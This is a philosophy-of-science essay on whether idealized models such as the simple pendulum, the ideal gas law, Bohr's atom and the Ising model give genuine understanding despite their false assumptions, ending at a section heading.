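# Can simplified models of complex systems give understanding as exact or causal models do?

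## What it means to understand a system through a simplified model

A scientific model is a stand-in that scientists study to learn about something else, called its target, such as a gas, an animal population or the Earth's climate. Some models are physical objects, such as a small wooden car in a wind tunnel, and others are sets of equations or computer programs. The standard examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* include the model of a gas as a collection of billiard balls and the Bohr model of the atom, in which electrons circle a nucleus on fixed orbits. Physicists use these models even though they know that molecules are not little balls and that electrons do not follow fixed orbits.

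A surrogate is a simpler model that stands in for a more complex system or model. El Skaf, Felline and colleagues (2024), in *Surrogative reasoning in the sciences*, list the usual reasons for using one. The target may be too far away (a black hole), too small (an elementary particle), too complex (the climate), too expensive to build (a full-size bridge), or wrong to experiment on (a patient). They add that philosophers have not settled what justifies applying conclusions about a surrogate to its target. Similarity is the obvious candidate, but it leaves open which similarities count and how much similarity is enough. Even with a faithful replica, results may not scale directly. Engineers who measure the water resistance of a 1:100 model ship cannot multiply by a hundred to get the resistance of the full-size ship, because the relation between the two is complicated and nonlinear.

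Scientists want simplified models to give them predictions and an understanding of the target system. Philosophers disagree about whether an account that everyone knows to be inexact can provide that understanding.

### Three claims that cannot all hold

The disagreement comes down to three claims, each plausible by itself:

1. Understanding rests on truth.
2. Simplified models contain falsehoods.
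3. Simplified models give understanding.

The billiard-ball model of a gas is false, yet physics teachers suppose that a student who has mastered it understands the gas. If only a true account can give understanding, the student does not understand the gas. Reiss (2012), in *The explanation paradox*, described a similar puzzle about explanation in economics: economic models are false, they nevertheless explain, and only true accounts explain. He found that none of the solutions other philosophers had proposed worked, and concluded that the paradox is genuine.

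Philosophers call the first claim the factivity of understanding. Catherine Elgin rejects it, while Ross (2023), in *The truth about better understanding?*, defends a strict version that leaves room for false assumptions.

The third claim has opponents too. Alexandrova and Northcott, in *It's Just a Feeling*, answer Reiss by denying that economic models explain anything. One of their examples is Hotelling's model, which economists use to explain why competing firms set up next to each other. Replacing the model's linear cost function with a quadratic one reverses its prediction about location. This should disturb anyone who thought the model had shown them why shops cluster, since the cost function seemed to have little to do with the insight. Alexandrova and Northcott credit economists' real successes, such as the design of auctions, to causal hypotheses that experimenters tested, and say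 the models only suggested those hypotheses.

This is a strong case against Hotelling's model, but it does not carry over to science as a whole. Alexandrova and Northcott accept frictionless planes in physics, at least for practical purposes, because models that use them have led to successful predictions and interventions. So whether a falsehood in a model is acceptable depends on what it helps the model achieve.

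### Understanding, and the feeling of it

The question is hard partly because "understanding" covers several things. One is explanatory understanding, which means grasping why something happens, including what would have made it turn out differently. Someone who grasps that faulty wiring burned the house down has at least some explanatory understanding of the fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes a dispute over how much more they need. Bradford Skow holds that a person can know that litmus paper turned red because it went into acid and still not understand why, because they don't know how acid turns the paper red. Stephen Grimm replies that this requirement would rule out most everyday understanding. People who chop onions, for example, understand why their eyes water without knowing the chemistry.

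A person can also understand a whole subject, such as the American Civil War or thermodynamics, which means seeing how its many parts fit together. Carter and Gordon, in *Objectual Understanding, Factivity and Belief*, point out that most high-school students have some understanding of Ptolemy's astronomy, in which everything revolves around the Earth. Those students understand a theory, but it would be odd to say that they therefore understand why the planets move as they do. Likewise, a person can know any simplified model thoroughly and still be wrong about the system it represents.

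People can feel that they understand something when they don't, as conspiracy theorists do. The philosopher Carl Hempel distrusted talk of understanding because a bad explanation can satisfy the person who asked for it. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people commonly think they know how a helicopter gets its lift or how pedals drive a bicycle, but are badly wrong. Henk de Regt, who has done much to revive understanding as a topic in the philosophy of science, holds that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Alexandrova and Northcott treat the "aha" experience as evidence of understanding, though weak evidence. Caution about this feeling matters more for simplified models than elsewhere, because short, clean models are the most likely to produce it.

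### Exactness, causes and what-if questions

An exact model leaves out and distorts nothing relevant at the level of detail considered. A causal model correctly predicts what would happen if something outside the system changed parts of it. A model can be exact without being causal. For example, a flawless record of barometer readings and the storms that followed them would be very useful for forecasting, because falling air pressure both lowers the needle and brings storms. But pushing the needle down by hand would not bring a storm, so the record would be misleading about the effect of that change.

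Pushing a barometer's needle is an intervention because it changes one variable from outside and leaves the rest of the mechanism as it was. If the experimenter first checks the air pressure and then sets the needle to match, storms will still follow the needle, and the experiment will seem to show that barometers cause weather. A drug trial goes wrong in another way when being handed the pill raises patients' hopes and those hopes speed their recovery. According to Hitchcock and Woodward, a proper intervention can affect the outcome only through the variable it targets. An intervention doesn't have to involve a human. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes it as a causal process of the right independent sort, so the idea also applies to the moon and the tides.

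James Woodward built a theory of explanation on this. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, argues that to explain something is to trace what it depends on, using generalizations that stay stable under certain changes. Such generalizations answer what-if questions: what would have happened to the outcome if this factor had been different? The theory offers some hope to the user of a simplified model, who may have many details wrong and still answer a good number of what-if questions correctly. (Causal modellers have worked out formal conditions under which a coarse causal model agrees with a finer one.)

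### Approximation and idealization

In *Approximation and Idealization*, Norton (2012) proposes distinguishing two of the ways falsehoods enter a model. An approximation is an inexact description of the target system, while an idealization is a different system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties describe the target inexactly.

His first example is a body that falls through a thin medium such as air. If the body has unit mass and the drag is proportional to its speed *v*, with a small friction coefficient *k*, then

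*v*(*t*) = (*g*/*k*)(1 − e^(−*kt*)) = *gt* − *gkt*²/2 + …

Early in the fall, the first term, *gt*, nearly equals the body's velocity. The equation *v* = *gt* is then an approximation, a slightly false statement about the real body. Imagining a second body that falls in a vacuum gives an idealization, for which *v* = *gt* is exactly true.

Norton uses the term "promotion" for the step from an inexact statement about a real system to an imaginary system that the statement describes exactly, and he shows that this step can fail. Biologists describe a growing colony of bacteria with a smooth exponential curve, which cannot be exactly right because bacteria come in whole numbers. The relative error shrinks as the colony grows, but the curve is not exactly true of an infinite colony, for which the growth law reduces to "infinity equals infinity". The curve is therefore a good approximation with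 no corresponding idealization. In other cases the ideal system exists but has the wrong properties. If a sphere of radius 1 is stretched along one axis into an ever longer ellipsoid, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, about 2.36, but the infinitely long cylinder at the limit of this process has a ratio of 2.

Whether one system can serve as an idealization of another also depends on the purpose. A clay brick can stand in for a wooden block if we want to know how blocks stack, but not if we want to know whether they float.

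### The pendulum

A weight hangs from a string of length *L*. Someone pulls it aside by an angle θ₀ from the vertical and lets go. How long does it take to swing across and back?

Physicists first swap the real object for an ideal pendulum, with all its mass at one point, a weightless string and no friction. That is an idealization in Norton's sense. Newton's laws then give the equation of motion

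θ″ = −(*g*/*L*) sin θ

where θ is the angle at a given moment and θ″ its acceleration. The sine makes this awkward to solve. For small angles, measured in radians, sin θ is close to θ: at 20 degrees the two differ by 2%. Put θ in place of sin θ and the solution is a simple oscillation, with the period that every physics student learns:

*T* = 2π√(*L*/*g*)

For a one-metre string the formula gives 2.006 seconds. Neither the mass of the weight nor the width of the swing appears in it.

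The exact period of the ideal pendulum is

*T* = 4√(*L*/*g*) ∫₀^(π/2) dφ / √(1 − sin²(θ₀/2) sin²φ)

The integral is an elliptic integral, which can't be written in terms of ordinary functions, so we compute it numerically or from a series that begins *T* = 2π√(*L*/*g*) (1 + θ₀²/16 + …). For a swing of 20 degrees, the one-metre pendulum takes 2.021 seconds, and the simple formula gives a period about 0.8% too short. This error is small, but a clock designed with the formula would lose some 27 seconds an hour at that swing. At 90 degrees the true period is 2.368 seconds, and the formula's figure is about 15% too short.

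The exact answer gives the pendulum's correct period, and it also correctly answers what happens if the swing is wider. A wider swing takes longer, and the period grows without limit as the starting point nears the top of the circle, whereas the simple formula gives the same period for every swing. The exact answer also gives the simple formula's error through the term θ₀²/16, which lets anyone decide in advance whether the simple formula is accurate enough.

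On some points, the exact integral adds nothing to the simple formula. The exact period, like the simple one, is √(*L*/*g*) multiplied by a number, and that number depends only on the angle of swing. Quadrupling the string's length therefore doubles the period at any angle. For a 90-degree swing, the simple formula gets the period wrong by 15% but the effect of lengthening the string exactly right. The integral is the exact solution of an idealized model, so it also leaves out a real pendulum's air resistance and the weight of its string.

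By Woodward's standard, the exact formula seems strictly better than the simple one, since it answers every what-if question the simple one answers and one more. Franklin-Hall (2016) argues more generally, in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, that early versions of the what-if theory can show that a less detailed explanation is not a mistake, but not that it is ever better. If nothing else mattered, the simple formula's only advantage would be that it saves work.

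De Regt calls a theory intelligible to scientists if they can recognize its characteristic qualitative consequences "without performing exact calculations", as quoted in a review of his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The physicist Richard Feynman said something similar in a 1947 letter, quoted in Galison's *Feynman's War* (1998). He wrote that by understanding he meant "nothing deep or accurate", only the ability to see some of what follows from the equations without solving them in detail.

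For example, a pendulum released from 90 degrees has a period 18% longer than the simple model predicts. Nobody can see this by inspecting the elliptic integral that gives the exact period. But someone who knows that the simple model replaces sin θ with θ can see why wide swings take longer. The sine of a large angle is smaller than the angle, so the real pull back towards the middle is weaker than in the simple model, and the pendulum returns more slowly. This explanation requires knowing both the simplified model and where it goes wrong. The integral confirms that wide swings take longer and gives the size of the effect.

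### Four questions for any simplified model

The puzzle is hard to settle in general terms, because "simplified" and "understanding" cover so much. Four narrower questions make it possible to examine one model at a time:

1. Does the model give the right answer about what would change under an intervention?
2. Do scientists know where the model fails, and by how much?
3. Does its success come from something that the target shares?
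4. Can a person see why its result follows without running it?

The simple pendulum formula correctly predicts how changing the length, gravity or mass affects the period, but it wrongly predicts that changing the width of the swing has no effect. It is therefore more useful to specify which interventions a simplified model gets right than to give a yes or no answer.

Anyone can calculate the pendulum model's error for any angle. Hotelling's model failed less predictably, when a change that looked harmless reversed its result. Most models of complex systems lie somewhere between these two, and often nobody has an exact solution to compare them with.

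Asking whether a model shares features with the real system helps detect success that comes from luck or fitting. A curve drawn through a hundred timings of a pendulum might match the next timing better than 2π√(*L*/*g*) does. Yet the formula works because the real weight, like the one in the model, is pulled back by a force that grows almost in proportion to its distance from the middle. It is less clear which features must be shared. A pendulum and an oscillating electric circuit obey the same equation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, even though the circuit has no swinging weight.

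De Regt's test for understanding is whether someone can see why a result follows, and this report applies it to models as well as theories. Whether someone passes depends on the person, so a physicist passes with the pendulum where a beginner does not. De Regt and Dieks (2003) accept this in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, where they hold that which theories count as intelligible varies with context and can change over time. The test is also too easy to pass on its own. De Regt adds that an explanation must fit the evidence and be consistent, but his reviewer objects that a just-so story, made up after the fact, could meet all of these conditions. Conversely, a model could answer every what-if question correctly, with known errors and for the right reasons, and still be impossible for anyone to follow. For de Regt, a scientist with such a model would not yet understand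 the target, but on the basic what-if theory it is hard to say what that scientist's explanation would lack.

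## The ideal gas: can a false assumption help to explain?

The standard model of a gas departs much further from the facts than the small-angle pendulum formula, which leaves out only a small term. The gas model treats molecules as points that have no size, exert no forces on each other and never collide. Real molecules take up room and attract one another, and in carbon dioxide at room temperature and ordinary pressure, each one hits others several billion times a second. Yet the model yields a law that chemists and engineers use every day, and it seems to explain why the law holds. Philosophers who disagree about truth and understanding have argued over this example more than almost any other.

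### Pressure from molecules that never collide

Put *N* molecules, each of mass *m*, in a cubic box with sides of length *L*. Follow one molecule and look only at its motion between the left and right walls, which has speed *v*ₓ. When the molecule hits the right wall, it bounces back at the same speed, so its momentum changes from *mv*ₓ to −*mv*ₓ and the wall receives 2*mv*ₓ. The molecule then travels to the left wall and back, a distance of 2*L*, which takes a time 2*L*/*v*ₓ. Force is momentum delivered per unit of time, so the molecule's average push on the right wall is

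2*mv*ₓ ÷ (2*L*/*v*ₓ) = *mv*ₓ²/*L*

To get the pressure *p*, add up the pushes of all *N* molecules and divide by the area of the wall, *L*². This gives *p* = *Nm*⟨*v*ₓ²⟩/*V*, where the angle brackets mean an average over all the molecules and *V* = *L*³ is the volume. If the molecules move equally in all directions, the average of *v*ₓ² is a third of the average of the full squared speed *v*². Hence

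*pV* = (1/3)*Nm*⟨*v*²⟩

Robert Boyle reported in 1662 that the pressure of a fixed amount of gas times its volume is constant. The equation explains why, once we add that the temperature *T* measures the molecules' average kinetic energy: ½*m*⟨*v*²⟩ = (3/2)*kT*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At a fixed temperature, nothing on the right-hand side depends on the volume, so *pV* stays the same. Putting in the temperature gives the ideal gas law, *pV* = *NkT*, which chemists write as *pV* = *nRT* for *n* moles of gas.

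We can also see the result without the algebra. If we push one wall inwards until the box is half as long, each molecule has half as far to travel between the two end walls, so it hits them twice as often. It hits the side walls as often as before, but they have half the area. The pressure therefore doubles on every wall.

Real molecules collide with each other, but this barely affects the pressure of a thin gas. When two molecules of equal mass meet head-on, they swap velocities, so the force on the walls is the same as if they had passed through each other. Other collisions send molecules in new directions, but in a gas at equilibrium they leave the overall mix of speeds and directions unchanged.

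Collisions do matter to whether the gas settles down. If the molecules in our smooth box never collided, and all of them started out moving between the left and right walls, they would press on those two walls for ever and never on the other four, and the factor of one third would be wrong. Doyle, Egan and colleagues, in *Non-Factive Understanding*, make a similar point about a more advanced derivation of the law. Pressure and temperature are well defined only in a gas that has reached equilibrium, and a gas needs some interaction between its molecules to get there. They conclude that the assumption of no interaction is both false and inconsistent with the rest of the derivation.

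### Adding size and attraction

In 1873 the Dutch physicist Johannes van der Waals corrected the law in two places. Molecules take up room, so he replaced the volume *V* with a smaller one, *V* − *nb*. They also attract each other, so a molecule about to hit the wall feels a pull back into the gas and hits less hard. This effect grows with the square of the density, because a denser gas has more molecules arriving at the wall and more molecules pulling on each of them. His equation is

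(*p* + *an*²/*V*²)(*V* − *nb*) = *nRT*

The constants *a* and *b* differ from gas to gas. For carbon dioxide, *a* is about 3.64 bar·L²/mol² and *b* about 0.0427 L/mol. For one mole at 300 K, the two equations compare as follows:

| Volume | Pressure, ideal gas | Pressure, van der Waals | Effect of halving the volume, ideal gas | Effect of halving the volume, van der Waals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 litres | 0.998 bar | 0.994 bar | × 2 | × 1.99 |
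| 1 litre | 24.9 bar | 22.4 bar | × 2 | × 1.78 |

A mole of gas at everyday pressure fills roughly 25 litres, and at that volume the two equations differ by about 0.4%. In one litre, the ideal gas law gives a pressure 11% higher than van der Waals's equation does. The molecules' size alone would raise the pressure from 24.9 to 26.1 bar, but their attraction lowers it by 3.6 bar. The measured pressure is close to 22 bar, so van der Waals's equation is much more accurate here, though it too fails near the critical point, where the difference between liquid and vapour vanishes.

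As with the pendulum, we can estimate the error of the simple formula in advance. For a gas that is not too dense, van der Waals's equation reduces to

*p* ≈ (*nRT*/*V*) [1 + (*n*/*V*)(*b* − *a*/*RT*)]

For carbon dioxide at 300 K, the term *b* − *a*/*RT* is about −0.1 litres per mole. The ideal gas law is therefore off by around 10% when a mole occupies one litre, 1% at ten litres and 0.4% at 25 litres.

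The size of the molecules and the attraction between them change the pressure in opposite directions, and at one temperature the two effects cancel. For carbon dioxide, van der Waals's equation gives a temperature of about 1,030 K (the measured value is nearer 700 K). In one litre at 1,030 K, the ideal gas law agrees with van der Waals's equation to within 0.2%, even though size and attraction each shift the pressure by more than 4%. So a close match does not prove that the factors left out of a model are unimportant.

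### Why the simple law survives

Chemists still explain the behaviour of gases with the ideal gas law, although they have had more accurate equations for a century and a half. In *Abandoning Veritism* (2026), Angela Potochnik thinks this is awkward for veritism, the view that explanations must be true, because a veritist ought to want a more accurate explanation as soon as one is available. A good test of any account of what the false assumptions do is therefore whether it explains why people keep them.

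The ideal gas law relates pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas, and it is approximately true of most gases under ordinary conditions. As Doyle and colleagues point out, it does not mention molecules. The false assumptions, such as "the molecules do not interact", are in the law's derivation. Philosophers disagree about what these assumptions contribute to understanding why the law holds.

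One answer is that it only saves work. Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, start from the virial equation, which physicists can derive without assuming that molecules ignore each other:

*pV*/*NkT* = 1 + *B*/*V* + *C*/*V*² + …

Here *B* comes from interactions between pairs of molecules, *C* from interactions between three at a time, and so on. In a thin gas, *V* is large, so every term after the 1 is tiny and the ideal gas law is left. Someone who follows this derivation learns, without assuming anything false, that interactions hardly matter in a thin gas. Sullivan and Khalifa infer that the false assumption makes the calculation easier and a certain fact more noticeable, but that these benefits are practical. They add that a falsehood doesn't gain value for knowledge just by being helpful. Some people might, for example, be able to grasp that Einstein's IQ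 is irrelevant to gases only by supposing that gas particles are sentient beings who have banished Einstein. That supposition would be silly even though it led them to a truth.

Convenience clearly explains some uses of the ideal gas law, but a computer solves van der Waals's equation just as quickly, and teachers still explain Boyle's law with molecules that never collide. This lets students see why the result follows. Sullivan and Khalifa count this as convenience too. They think people who feel that the simple model gives more understanding are confusing how easy the model is to follow with how well they understand the gas. They grant that scientists may need to be able to follow a model to gain understanding from it, but say nobody has shown that being easy to follow has any value for knowledge. For de Regt, being able to see what follows from a theory is part of understanding, so he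 would not call it a mere convenience. Much of the dispute is about whether easy calculation and salience help us to know things. *Non-Factive Understanding*, which Khalifa co-wrote, assumes that they do and defends the view that falsehoods can provide understanding, but he later rejected that assumption.

Michael Strevens would keep the simple model for a different reason. He thinks it explains a thin gas better than a model that includes the forces between molecules. In his account, a good explanation cites only difference-makers, the factors that affect whether the thing being explained happens. When a stray baseball breaks a window, the players' shouts also make the glass vibrate, but only the ball makes a difference to whether it breaks, so a good explanation mentions the ball and leaves out the shouts. In a passage that Ross quotes, Strevens writes that an idealizing explanation "correctly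 represents certain actual factors as not making a difference". On this view, setting the forces between molecules to zero marks them as irrelevant, and a derivation that included them would wrongly suggest that they matter.

This works well for carbon dioxide in 25 litres. It works less well in one litre, where attraction lowers the pressure by more than 3 bar, unless we only want to explain why squeezing the gas raises the pressure a good deal. Sullivan and Khalifa also point out that the assumption is right to mark a factor as irrelevant only because the more accurate derivation agrees. If the interaction terms had stayed large, the same assumption would have marked an important factor as irrelevant. So Strevens can explain why people keep the false assumption once they know it is harmless, but they have to learn that it is harmless from another source.

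Elgin and Potochnik go further and hold that the falsehood helps because it is false. In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, Elgin (2022) describes representations whose inaccuracy gives us access to features of the world that are otherwise hard to see. They do this by exemplifying those features, as a tailor's swatch exemplifies the colour and weave of a cloth but not its size. The ideal gas exemplifies how pressure depends on volume and temperature. Elgin compares such models to telescopes, which extend normal sight, rather than to spectacles, which correct bad sight. She argues that even someone who could calculate everything about a complicated system might miss the pattern it shares with other systems, because too much detail hides it.

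On Elgin's view, the ideal gas law is unsurprisingly still used, since a more detailed equation would not show the common pattern as clearly. But the falsehood may not itself give us understanding. Le Bihan, in *Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods* (2021), reads Elgin as saying only that falsehoods help us reach the truths in a model, and argues that the model's value ultimately rests on those truths.

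Potochnik's version puts more weight on what people want to know. In *Idealization and Many Aims*, a summary of her 2017 book, she describes a can of hairspray left in a car on a hot day. The pressure in the can rises, as the ideal gas law predicts for a gas heated in a fixed volume. The car is hot because sunlight enters through the windows more easily than radiated heat leaves. Both patterns are present, and which one gives understanding depends on whether someone is asking about the can or the car. Because many causes act at once, she says, "we lie a little bit" to make one pattern stand out.

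Unlike Strevens, Potochnik allows people to idealize away factors that do make a difference, as long as these are incidental to the pattern they care about. She thinks it can be right to explain a gas's pressure with the ideal gas law even when forces between the molecules shift the pressure somewhat. Of all the accounts, hers gives the most direct reason why people keep a less accurate law. But she does not say how large a shift is acceptable, except that this depends on the purpose. An 11% error might not matter to a teacher but could matter a great deal to an engineer designing a gas cylinder.

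Several other philosophers accept that false assumptions are useful but deny that they are part of the understanding itself. Christopher Pincock holds that a genuine explanation consists of truths, and Insa Lawler that idealizations make understanding possible without being part of it. For Boyle's law, the explanation would then be that molecules exert pressure by hitting the walls, that they hit the walls more often when they have less distance to travel, and that forces between them hardly matter in a thin gas. These claims are all true. The false assumption helped us to grasp them, and we may continue to need that help.

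Potochnik replies that an idealization describes the system, so it is more than an external aid to explanation. Her example is a biological model that needs some assumption about how traits pass from parents to offspring, and uses a simple, false one. Likewise, nobody can work out a gas molecule's path without specifying the forces on it, and setting them to zero is one way to do that. The false assumption is therefore part of the derivation, but Pincock can still deny that every part of a derivation is part of the explanation.

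Khalifa's 2017 book takes the more relaxed position that understanding requires belief in an approximately true explanation. Doyle and colleagues doubt that "molecules do not interact" is approximately true. We know how close "three o'clock" is to the truth at 3:01, but they see no comparable way to judge the claim about molecules. I think the answer depends on whether we count time or collisions. When a mole of gas fills 25 litres, neighbouring molecules are on average about ten molecular diameters apart, so a molecule spends most of its time beyond the reach of the others. If we count collisions, the claim is far from true. Even if the claim is approximately true, that only permits the simple model and gives no reason to prefer it to a closer approximation.

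Rice (2021), in *Understanding Realism*, separates the model from the understanding it provides. He holds that to understand something is to grasp true information about what it does and does not depend on, and to fit this information into a larger body of mostly true beliefs. Scientists can extract such information from a very inaccurate model without believing the model, so they can use conflicting models of the same thing. Physicists have more than thirty models of the atomic nucleus, some of which treat its particles as nearly independent and others as strongly bound together. Likewise, a chemist can use both the ideal gas law and van der Waals's equation for the same cylinder of gas without holding contradictory beliefs about its molecules.

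Rice's view also suggests a reason other than convenience for keeping the ideal gas. To find how much the size and attraction of carbon dioxide molecules affect the pressure in one litre, we need to know what the pressure would be without them, which is 24.9 bar. Van der Waals's equation gives 22.4 bar, so together they lower the pressure by about 2.5 bar. It is true that a gas of non-interacting points would have a pressure of 24.9 bar, although no such gas exists. The virial equation also contains the ideal gas, as the term 1 that all the other terms correct. Chemists have kept the ideal gas law partly because the better equations describe departures from it.

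Ross reaches a similar conclusion by comparing two learners who have the same true beliefs about a subject, one of whom also holds a false belief. The false belief does not seem to add any understanding. In the case of the gas, a student who knows how pressure depends on impacts, and when interactions matter, gains no understanding by also believing that molecules never collide.

These arguments persuade me that our understanding of a gas consists of truths, mostly about what its pressure depends on, and that the false assumptions are a very good way to reach those truths. Potochnik would say that this view is possible but unhelpful, because rushing to save truth distracts us from why the falsehoods are useful. That is a reasonable complaint about emphasis, but it does not show that believing something false about a gas helps anyone understand it better.

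### Checking a false assumption

On any of these views, scientists need a way to tell harmless falsehoods from harmful ones. In 1985 Ernan McMullin described a method, now called de-idealization, of putting the missing complications back and checking whether the result still holds. John Earman later stated the related principle that an effect is not genuine if it disappears when the idealizations are removed. In *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (2026), Luo and Chua defend a version of de-idealization against its critics.

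We can check the ideal gas model's results by putting van der Waals's corrections back in. Halving a volume of 25 litres still multiplies the pressure by 1.99, so the near-doubling does not depend on leaving them out. In the model, a gas also stays a gas however hard we squeeze it, because its molecules don't attract each other. This result fails the check, since real carbon dioxide at 300 K turns liquid at about 67 bar.

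Critics object that nobody can carry out the check completely. Michael Weisberg says its goal is a complete, undistorted representation of the target. Tarja Knuuttila and Mary Morgan argue that the method assumes scientists start with the real system and simplify it, so that they could retrace their steps. In practice, scientists often start with a simple model and add details later. Potochnik's 2017 book says that idealizations are rampant and that scientists make little effort to remove them or control their influence.

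Luo and Chua accept that full reversal is impossible, because nobody has a complete representation of anything. If a model needed one to be justified, they say, even the best models in physics would be unjustified until someone found a final theory. They conclude that the critics have refuted only an unrealistic standard, and that it is enough to show that a model is close to a less idealized one in the respects that matter for the purpose at hand. A stick figure is close enough to a person for studying how the legs swing in walking, but not for studying facial expressions.

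Van der Waals's equation meets this weaker standard. It still treats molecules as featureless hard spheres, but it is more realistic than the ideal gas law, and it reduces to that law if *a* and *b* are zero. Nobody can change the values of *a* and *b* for real carbon dioxide, but an experimenter can thin out the gas until the terms that contain them are negligible. Luo and Chua add that someone who has checked the ideal gas law in this way may still have good reasons to use it instead of van der Waals's equation. This seems right to me, and it greatly weakens Potochnik's argument from practice. The continued use of the ideal gas law shows that scientists do not always want to replace an idealization, but they can still need to know when it is safe to use.

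The ideal gas is an easy case because each of van der Waals's constants corrects one false assumption. In *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, Rice argues that many models distort their targets as a whole, so scientists cannot separate the accurate parts from the inaccurate ones. Luo and Chua agree that scientists cannot always adjust one assumption at a time. They describe other ways to check a model, such as looking for the same feature in a model built by quite different methods, or comparing its predictions with measurements as scientists refine it.

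Their example of this last method is the model of the hydrogen atom that Niels Bohr published in 1913. Bohr assumed that the electron moves around a fixed nucleus on certain permitted orbits, that it obeys Newton's mechanics, and that it gives off no radiation while it stays on one orbit. According to the physics of the time, a circling charge should radiate. The energies of the permitted orbits are

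*E*ₙ = −13.6 eV / *n*², for *n* = 1, 2, 3, …

and the atom gives off light when the electron drops from one orbit to a lower one. From the charge and mass of the electron, the speed of light and Planck's constant, Bohr could calculate the Rydberg constant, which fixes the wavelengths of hydrogen's light. The result agreed with measurement to three figures.

Physicists then relaxed some of the assumptions. Letting the nucleus move changes the predicted constant by about one part in 1,800. In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld replaced Newton's mechanics with Einstein's relativity. This makes only a small difference because the electron in the lowest orbit moves at less than 1% of the speed of light. His version predicted the fine structure of the spectrum, a tiny splitting of the spectral lines, and it reduces to Bohr's for slow electrons. Physicists still treated the proton as having no internal structure,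 as nobody yet knew what was inside it. Luo and Chua argue that physicists in the 1920s were nevertheless somewhat justified in using Bohr's model of hydrogen.

Later measurements showed that the model gave the wrong energy for helium, which has two electrons, and refinements did not remove such discrepancies. Physicists were losing confidence in the model before Erwin Schrödinger published his quantum theory of the atom in 1926. Schrödinger's theory gives the same basic energies for hydrogen but no definite orbit for the electron, so by Earman's principle the energy levels are genuine and the orbits are not.

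Alisa Bokulich argues that Bohr's model explains hydrogen's spectrum even though it is a fiction that physicists cannot turn into quantum mechanics by removing its idealizations. Luo and Chua reply that physicists took the model seriously because its predictions matched measurements and kept improving as they refined it. I think this is a better reason to trust the model's energies than to trust its explanation. The electron in Bohr's lowest orbit has one unit of orbital angular momentum, whereas in quantum mechanics it has none. Using the model to explain why hydrogen has a lowest energy therefore gives the right number from a wrong account of what the electron is doing. The ideal gas model's explanation of pressure is more trustworthy, because real molecules do press on the walls of their container by hitting them.

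## Fluids and magnets at the critical point: when the details do not matter

No choice of constants makes van der Waals's equation accurate near the critical point. A far cruder model, a grid of arrows that each point up or down, gets the behaviour there right. The grid looks nothing like a fluid, which is a difficulty for the view that a model explains by resembling its target.

### The critical point

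If the right amount of carbon dioxide is sealed in a strong glass tube at room temperature, liquid collects at the bottom with vapour above it. As the tube warms, the liquid expands and the vapour gets denser. At 31 °C the two densities become equal and the surface between them disappears. This temperature and the corresponding pressure, about 73 atmospheres, define the critical point of carbon dioxide. Similarly, a magnet weakens as it is heated, until its magnetization reaches zero at its own critical temperature, *T*c.

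Physicists describe both changes with an order parameter, a quantity that is zero on one side of a transition and not on the other. For a fluid it is the difference in density between liquid and vapour, and for a magnet it is the magnetization. Just below the critical temperature, both follow the same kind of law:

order parameter ∝ ((*T*c − *T*)/*T*c)^β

The critical exponent β determines the shape of the curve. When a fluid moves eight times closer to its critical temperature, the density difference falls to 35% of what it was if β is 0.5, and to 51% if β is 0.326.

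Van der Waals's equation gives β = 0.5, whatever the values of *a* and *b*. Real fluids share a different value. *Universality and RG Explanations* (Batterman, 2017) reproduces a 1945 graph by E. A. Guggenheim in which the data for eight fluids, each scaled by its own critical temperature and density, fall on one curve. *Idealizations and Analogies* (Rodriguez, 2021) gives the same β of about 0.33 for fluids, magnets whose atoms can point only along one axis, and alloys of two elements that change from an orderly arrangement to a random one.

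| System | β |
|---|---|
| Van der Waals's equation | 0.5 |
| Carbon dioxide and xenon, measured (1971 figures) | 0.35 |
| Fluids, single-axis magnets and two-element alloys, measured | about 0.33 |
| Grid of arrows in three dimensions | 0.326 |
| Grid of arrows in two dimensions | 0.125 |

The match looked weaker in the 1971 figures that Batterman takes from the physicist Leo Kadanoff, which were 0.315 for the three-dimensional grid and 0.35 for the fluids.

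### A grid of arrows

The grid is the Ising model, which physicists devised in the 1920s to explain magnetism. Each site *i* holds an arrow, with *s*ᵢ = +1 for up and −1 for down. The energy of an arrangement is

*E* = −*J* Σ *s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ − *h* Σ *s*ᵢ

where the first sum runs over pairs of neighbours, *J* is the strength of their coupling and *h* is an outside magnetic field. Neighbours that agree lower the energy. An arrangement's probability is proportional to e^(−*E*/*kT*), so the arrows tend to line up when it is cold and point at random when it is hot.

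Rodriguez reports that physicists came to regard the model as a failure because quantum mechanics explained the origin of magnetism differently. The model is no more realistic for fluids. An up arrow can represent a small cell containing a molecule and a down arrow an empty cell, but then the molecules have no speed or shape and sit only at fixed positions.

The Ising model describes molecules more crudely than van der Waals's equation does, but it describes fluctuations more accurately. Near the critical point, a fluid contains droplets of liquid inside bubbles of vapour inside larger droplets, and so on over a great range of sizes. The correlation length, roughly the size of the largest patches, grows without limit as the temperature approaches *T*c. Van der Waals's equation leaves these patches out because it treats each molecule as responding to the average density of the whole gas. In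 the Ising model, each arrow responds only to its neighbours, so patches of any size can form.

Both models need someone to choose their constants before they can predict the critical temperature. With the constants given earlier for carbon dioxide, van der Waals's equation gives the correct value, 304 K, but chemists usually choose *a* and *b* to match the measured critical point. In the Ising model, the critical temperature depends on the value chosen for *J*. So the details of the molecules do affect the critical temperature, and only β and a few similar quantities are independent of them.

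Lars Onsager solved the two-dimensional Ising model exactly in 1944. According to *Critical Ising Model on the Periodic Cubic Lattice* (2026), the three-dimensional model can't be solved exactly in this way and isn't simple enough for an averaging theory like van der Waals's. Its exponents come from numerical work by several independent methods. Simulations with random sampling give 0.036284 for the exponent η. In *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor*, Chang, Dommes and colleagues (2024) obtained 0.0362976 without simulating a grid, using consistency conditions on any system that looks the same at all scales. Their exponents give β = 0.32642.

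### Dropping every second arrow

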